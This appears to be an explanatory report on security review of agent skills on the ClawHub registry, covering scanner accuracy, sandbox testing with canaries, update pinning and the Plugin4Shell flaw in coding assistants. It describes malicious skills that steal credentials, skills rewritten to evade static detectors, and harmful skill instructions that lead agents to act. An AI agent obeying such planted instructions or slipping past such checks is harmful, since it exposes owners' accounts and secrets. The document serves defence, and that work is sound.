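For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) collected all of ClawHub's public listings in June 2026 and reconstructed an earlier count for 20 March. The number of listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in those 91 days. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March. Reviewing each of those for ten minutes would have taken about 4,370 hours, or a month's work for around 27 full-time reviewers.

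Nearly every listing (99.82%) named an owner, which gives the registry an account to ban if something goes wrong. There was much less evidence that other people had examined the skills, since only 1.72% of listings had a comment and 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Some users will have read a skill without leaving either, but a newcomer can't tell. Skills also became harder for outsiders to check during the study, because the public repository of published skill files became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped returning the text of comments.

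Downloads are a poor substitute for review. The top tenth of listings received 46.93% of all downloads, while half the listings had 515 or fewer. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads, stars, number of versions and four other simple features predicted which listings would still be there later. None did so reliably. Listings with more downloads were more likely to disappear in the March data but more likely to stay in the June data, and the direction reversed again when they looked only at listings created before 20 March. These results show that what popularity predicts can change quickly in a registry that doubles in size within three months. They don't show that popularity is useless as a sign of safety, because authors withdraw harmless skills too.

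### What the files ask for

Xiong and Zhang also searched the skills' text for evidence of twelve kinds of privileged capability, such as running shell commands, using credentials or deleting things. Of the 64,324 skills they could read, 85.06% contained evidence of at least one, and a quarter contained evidence of four or more. Evidence of shell commands appeared in 58.08%, network access in 57.06% and destructive actions in 1.61%.

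These percentages describe what skills mention, which may differ from what they do. The detector searched the text for patterns and counted any web address as network access, so a link to a help page could match. Nobody has yet checked the detector against human judgement. Even so, the figures show that a registry couldn't reject every skill that might run a command without losing more than half its catalogue. Someone has to decide whether the access fits the skill's purpose. For example, reading every file in a folder makes sense for a backup skill but not for one that converts recipes to metric units.

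### ClawHub's automated checks

ClawHub tries to make that judgement automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main test is whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents fit together in the way a user would expect. Each skill's audit combines three parts:

- SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker Nvidia, which looks for risks in the skill's instructions and declared capabilities. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes its findings as advisory, so none of them blocks an installation by itself.
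- A.I.G, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which checks the instructions for known patterns of vulnerability. It can't inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them.
- ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, which weighs the other findings together with the files and any explanation from the publisher.

The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page also listed VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, but the current version no longer does. OpenClaw had announced VirusTotal as a partner and promised that it would scan every skill on ClawHub.

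The audit gives each skill two easily confused labels, a risk level and a status. The risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended, which is roughly its blast radius. The status indicates how the owner should respond. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" and "Warn" mean she should read the findings before installing the skill, and "Malicious" means she shouldn't install it. An honest skill that posts to her social media account might therefore get "Review" with a medium risk. ClawHub omits low-confidence findings from the public result, and OpenClaw states that a pass is no guarantee.

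None of this covers the third question, at least as ClawHub described its process in May. ClawHub said ClawScan "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes", so the audit is based on reading the skill's text and code.

OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes a check before each installation or update of a community skill, which refuses any release that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. If the status is "Review", the program prints a link to the findings and continues the installation. That may be fine when a person is at the keyboard, but nobody reads the link when a scheduled agent installs the skill at night. An owner can set an installation policy that stops any unattended installation that produces a warning. Skills from official publishers bypass the check. It also doesn't cover skills listed from the skills.sh registry, which are labeled "Not scanned by ClawHub".

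A bigger practical problem is the number of findings. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) collected audit reports for about 85,000 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91.4% of them, and A.I.G. did so for 55.2%. When nine in ten skills have a finding, knowing that a skill has one helps an owner very little in choosing, and she will probably stop opening the reports.

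### Three scanners, 23,702 disagreements

The scanners that Xiong and Zhang compared were part of an earlier version of this process. One used a language model, one searched for suspicious patterns without running the skill (static analysis), and the third was VirusTotal. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but only 446 were flagged by all three. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 98% of the flagged listings.

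Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. Antivirus engines recognise known malicious files and web addresses, while a language model can flag a paragraph of instructions that no antivirus engine would detect. Most flags also meant only that a skill was suspicious. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, and VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

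To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers worked separately, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy or money. Access to something sensitive was not enough by itself. They flagged 69 skills and cleared 111.

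The 180 came from a pool of 276, and the published rates are weighted to describe that pool. Working back from the rates, the human reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276. The counts below are rounded:

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Reviewers agreed | Concerns missed | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 97 | 65 | 42 | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 31 | 23 | 84 | 21.67% | 74.84% |
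| VirusTotal | 53 | 27 | 80 | 25.11% | 50.74% |

Sensitivity is the share of the reviewers' concerns that a scanner found. The language-model scanner found 65 of 107, or about 61%. Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with. They agreed with 65 of the same scanner's 97 flags, or about 67%. A scanner can improve one measure at the expense of the other. Static analysis flagged few skills and was usually right about them, but it missed about four out of five concerns. The precision figures are too uncertain to rank static analysis above the language model, since each could be off by ten percentage points or more.

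Combining the three scanners adds little to using the language-model scanner alone. An owner who avoided every skill flagged by any of the three would avoid 70 of the 107 that raised concerns, only five more than with the language-model scanner. She would also turn down 52 skills that the reviewers would have cleared. No scanner flagged the other 154 of the 276 skills, but the reviewers would have flagged about 37 of them.

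A flag from the human reviewers meant "needs human review", not "malicious", so these results are not malware detection rates. A skill that sends the owner's address to a mapping service without telling her might deserve a flag although it contains no malware, and it would be odd to blame an antivirus engine for missing it. The pool was also unusual because Xiong and Zhang included only skills whose current version exactly matched an archive from March, to be sure that everyone was judging the same files. This left less than half a percent of the listings that all three scanners covered, and skills that nobody had updated for three months may differ from the rest of the registry. ClawHub has also changed its scanners since the study.

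The figures are still good evidence that a scanner's "not flagged" shouldn't settle the matter. Researchers have also got deliberately harmful skills past scanners.

### Testing a skill by running it

Running a skill in a sandbox lets a reviewer see what it does instead of predicting it from the files. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. The skill runs in a disposable environment with limits on processing power, memory, network access and time. The environment contains an imitation home folder with credentials that don't work. Each run also has its own canary, a fake secret that exists nowhere else. If the canary appears in outgoing traffic, the testers know which skill took it and in which run, even if the theft fails.

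The largest published result comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which started with 98,380 skills. Static analysis narrowed these to 4,287 candidates, and 762 of those behaved suspiciously in a sandbox. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in five. Most of the others were legitimate tools that have to handle secrets, such as password managers and security testing programs. Human review is needed because a sandbox can record that a skill read a key but can't determine whether it had a good reason to.

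Those 157 skills are 0.16% of the collection, far below the shares that auditors reported for ClawHub early in the year. The true share was probably higher, because a skill was counted only if static analysis marked it as suspicious, it misbehaved during the test and both researchers judged it malicious. If 0.16% of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three scanners covered were malicious, that would be about 99 skills, but the scanners flagged more than 24,000. At most one in 240 flagged skills would be malicious. Even if the true share were ten times as high, at most one in 24 would be.

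*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) tested OpenClaw skills with runs designed around what each skill was supposed to do. The evaluation included 20 malicious skills rewritten over several rounds to avoid detection. Static detectors largely failed after one or two rounds, while the run-time method caught at least 19 of the 20 in every round. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that even a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about one in seven.

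A test run can show that a skill is harmful more reliably than it can show that a skill is safe. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns that a single attempt doesn't cover everything a skill might do. This is partly because a language model chooses which actions to attempt, and it may choose differently next time or refuse. In the experiments by Wang, Tu and colleagues, the harmful written instruction that usually worked on Sonnet 4.5 worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in only 3.3% of runs. If a tester ran such a skill five times with Opus and the runs were independent, there would be about an 85% chance that the instruction failed every time, yet it would usually work on an owner's agent running Sonnet. *From Instructions to Exploits* therefore records a run as "inconclusive" if the model refuses, time runs out or the suspicious part never starts. A registry that reported such runs as "clean" could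 be treating the testing model's caution as evidence that the skill is safe.

### Why approval expires

When a skill's author publishes an update, any earlier review covers only the parts that stayed the same. The Paperclip skills on skills.sh, for example, were harmless for their first six days.

Authors can also lose control of their skills. AIR, the security company that reported the TrojanPony campaign, says it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, and that a skill it built reached more than 26,000 agents. Both numbers are AIR's own, but if even one maintainer's account is hijacked, the people who installed that skill can no longer rely on an earlier review.

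The usual remedy is pinning, in which the owner or the registry fixes a skill at one version and the software won't replace it until somebody removes the pin. OpenClaw's *CLI*, in a version from May 2026, describes a command for pinning skills. A general update skips pinned skills, and even a forced installation can't overwrite them. Without a pin, an owner trying to repair a skill may unknowingly install new code. Red Hat (2026) warns of this for Claude Code plug-ins, where reinstalling one fetches whatever its repository's default branch contains at that moment.

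Pinning a skill also preserves its security flaws. It doesn't freeze anything outside the skill's own files, such as the product list that money-radar fetched from its publisher's website. One review is enough for such content only if the owner saves a copy and has the skill read that instead. If the content has to be current, the owner has to trust whoever runs the website for as long as she uses the skill.

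### Plugin4Shell

Software must also enforce a pin correctly. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. A marketplace can pin each of their plugins, or add-ons, to a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of the source code. The assistants requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the assistant would report that it had installed the reviewed version.

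The victim didn't have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the substituted code could reach an already installed plugin when the marketplace next moved its pin to a newer version. Even if the marketplace had reviewed that version properly, it had no influence over what code arrived.

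The repair is simple. After fetching the code, the assistant compares it with the pin and stops if the two differ, which Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes as a one-line fix. AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. By the time it published, they had responded as follows:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
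| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and won't fix it |

GitHub replied that its own platform blocks the deceptive names the attack on Copilot needs. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' answer that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning. That removes the flaw, but those users then need another way to make sure they get the reviewed version.

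AIR demonstrated the flaw with its own working attacks, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are independent evidence that the problem was real. AIR's report doesn't cover OpenClaw, and the exact flaw may not exist there. But the general mistake of requesting a version without checking that it arrived could occur in any installer.

### Reviewing the invoice skill

An owner can combine these checks into a procedure. Suppose the owner in our example applies it to the invoice skill, one of her six, before giving that skill access to her real mail.

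1. She reads every file. ClawHub lets her list and open a skill's files before installing it, as long as they are text and not too large. If there were a file she couldn't open, she would count it as unread and look for another skill.
2. She compares the access with the purpose. Filing invoices requires reading attachments and writing to one folder. It doesn't require sending mail, deleting anything or using the card, and the script has no reason to contact the internet, because it only looks for a date in a PDF. She copies the few useful lines from the linked page about date formats into the instructions and removes the link.
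3. She pins the version and records a hash of the folder, so that she can tell later whether anything in it has changed. OpenClaw also has a command for verifying an installed skill, but it looks up ClawHub's stored scan and doesn't start a new one.
4. She runs the skill in isolation, with dummy credentials. She uses a spare machine, a new mailbox with ten made-up invoices and a file containing a fake key, and repeats the test on a schedule, with the same model that her real agent uses. If the script tries to open the key file or connect to a website, she has her answer. If the run stops halfway, she doesn't yet have one.
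5. She reviews each update before removing the pin. Suppose version 1.5 adds currency conversion, and its script now contacts a website for exchange rates. The change may be perfectly honest, but the script that reads her invoices can now also send data out. She can stay with the old version or allow connections to that one site.

Her copy no longer matches any version on ClawHub because she edited the instructions in the second step, so in the third step she should take the hash after making her changes. OpenClaw's updater compares the local files with known versions and won't overwrite her edited copy unless she forces it.

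If she later learns that the skill is malicious, she should first stop the agent and revoke every credential the skill could have reached, including the mail and cloud tokens and any keys on the same machine, because stolen copies work without the skill. Then she should uninstall the skill and look for anything it may have left behind, such as scheduled jobs, notes in the agent's memory and forwarding rules in her mailbox. She should issue new credentials only once the machine is clean or rebuilt, because a hidden job that is still running may collect them. She should do the same if ClawHub hides or blocks the listing without explaining why. OpenClaw notes that such holds sometimes turn out to be false positives, but going a week without automatic invoice filing does little harm while she waits to find out.

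Most people can't judge a script by reading it. The owner could ask a language model to explain it in a separate session that has no tools and no access to her accounts, although text in the skill might mislead that model too. A simpler solution is to prefer short skills without scripts. Reviews also take time, and an owner who can't keep up with them probably has too many skills. If a first review takes 20 minutes and an update takes five, six skills that each change once a month need two hours of review at the start and half an hour a month afterwards.

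### What a registry can do for everyone

A registry can do most of this review once for thousands of owners, and it can spot patterns that no single owner can, such as the same script appearing under 30 different names. It can read and scan every file, compare the requested access with the skill's stated purpose, run the skill with fake credentials, and repeat these checks for every update. It should also make sure that each installation delivers exactly the files it reviewed, although Plugin4Shell shows that the agent has to verify this when it receives them.

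ClawHub has too many skills for people to review them all, but a registry could cover a large share of downloads by reviewing the most popular skills first. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the most downloaded tenth of the June listings would take about 1,090 hours, or a month for seven reviewers, and those skills accounted for nearly half of all downloads. Xiong and Zhang would rank skills partly by the access they request, once someone has shown that the detector is reliable. Either approach can miss new skills with few downloads, which is how most malicious skills start. A registry could block automatic installation of new skills with few downloads until a test run is complete.

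Xiong and Zhang also want registries to show which version a review examined, when it took place, and whether the result came from a metadata check, an automated scan or a person. An owner could act on a notice that a person read version 1.2 in June and nobody has tested 1.3, even though it is less reassuring than a green badge. The registry also has to warn people who have already installed a skill if a later review finds a problem. For a scheduled agent, that warning should reach the owner by a route that doesn't depend on the agent, because the agent may be running the affected skill.
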